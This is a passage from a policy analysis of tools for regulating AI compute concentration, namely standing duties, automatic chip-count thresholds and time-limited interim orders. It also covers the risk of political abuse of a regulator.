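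Standing duties save regulators the time it takes to prove market power in each new case, but enforcing them still takes time. The European Commission took about 13 months to fine Apple under the Digital Markets Act after opening the case. A company can also spend heavily on complying with a rule written for last year's products while the problem moves elsewhere.

**Automatic triggers** impose a duty as soon as a company crosses a threshold, without any decision by officials. They are the fastest of these tools and the hardest for officials to use to favor allies or punish opponents. But they can catch the wrong companies. If a law covers anyone with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the industry's total doubles every nine months, the share of the total needed to reach the threshold will fall to less than a sixth of its original level after two years. A threshold set as a share of the national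 total avoids this, but companies would dispute the total, and some would split their holdings between subsidiaries.

Triggers seem best for duties that do little harm if they apply by mistake, such as reporting chip numbers and keeping allocation records. An authority with those records could decide on an interim order in weeks, but forced sales should wait for a full case.

Letting a regulator act faster also makes political control of it more dangerous. A president who can dismiss the regulator could use an interim order to cut a disliked company off from its largest customer before a court has heard the evidence. The law could make each interim order lapse after a few weeks unless a judge extends it.
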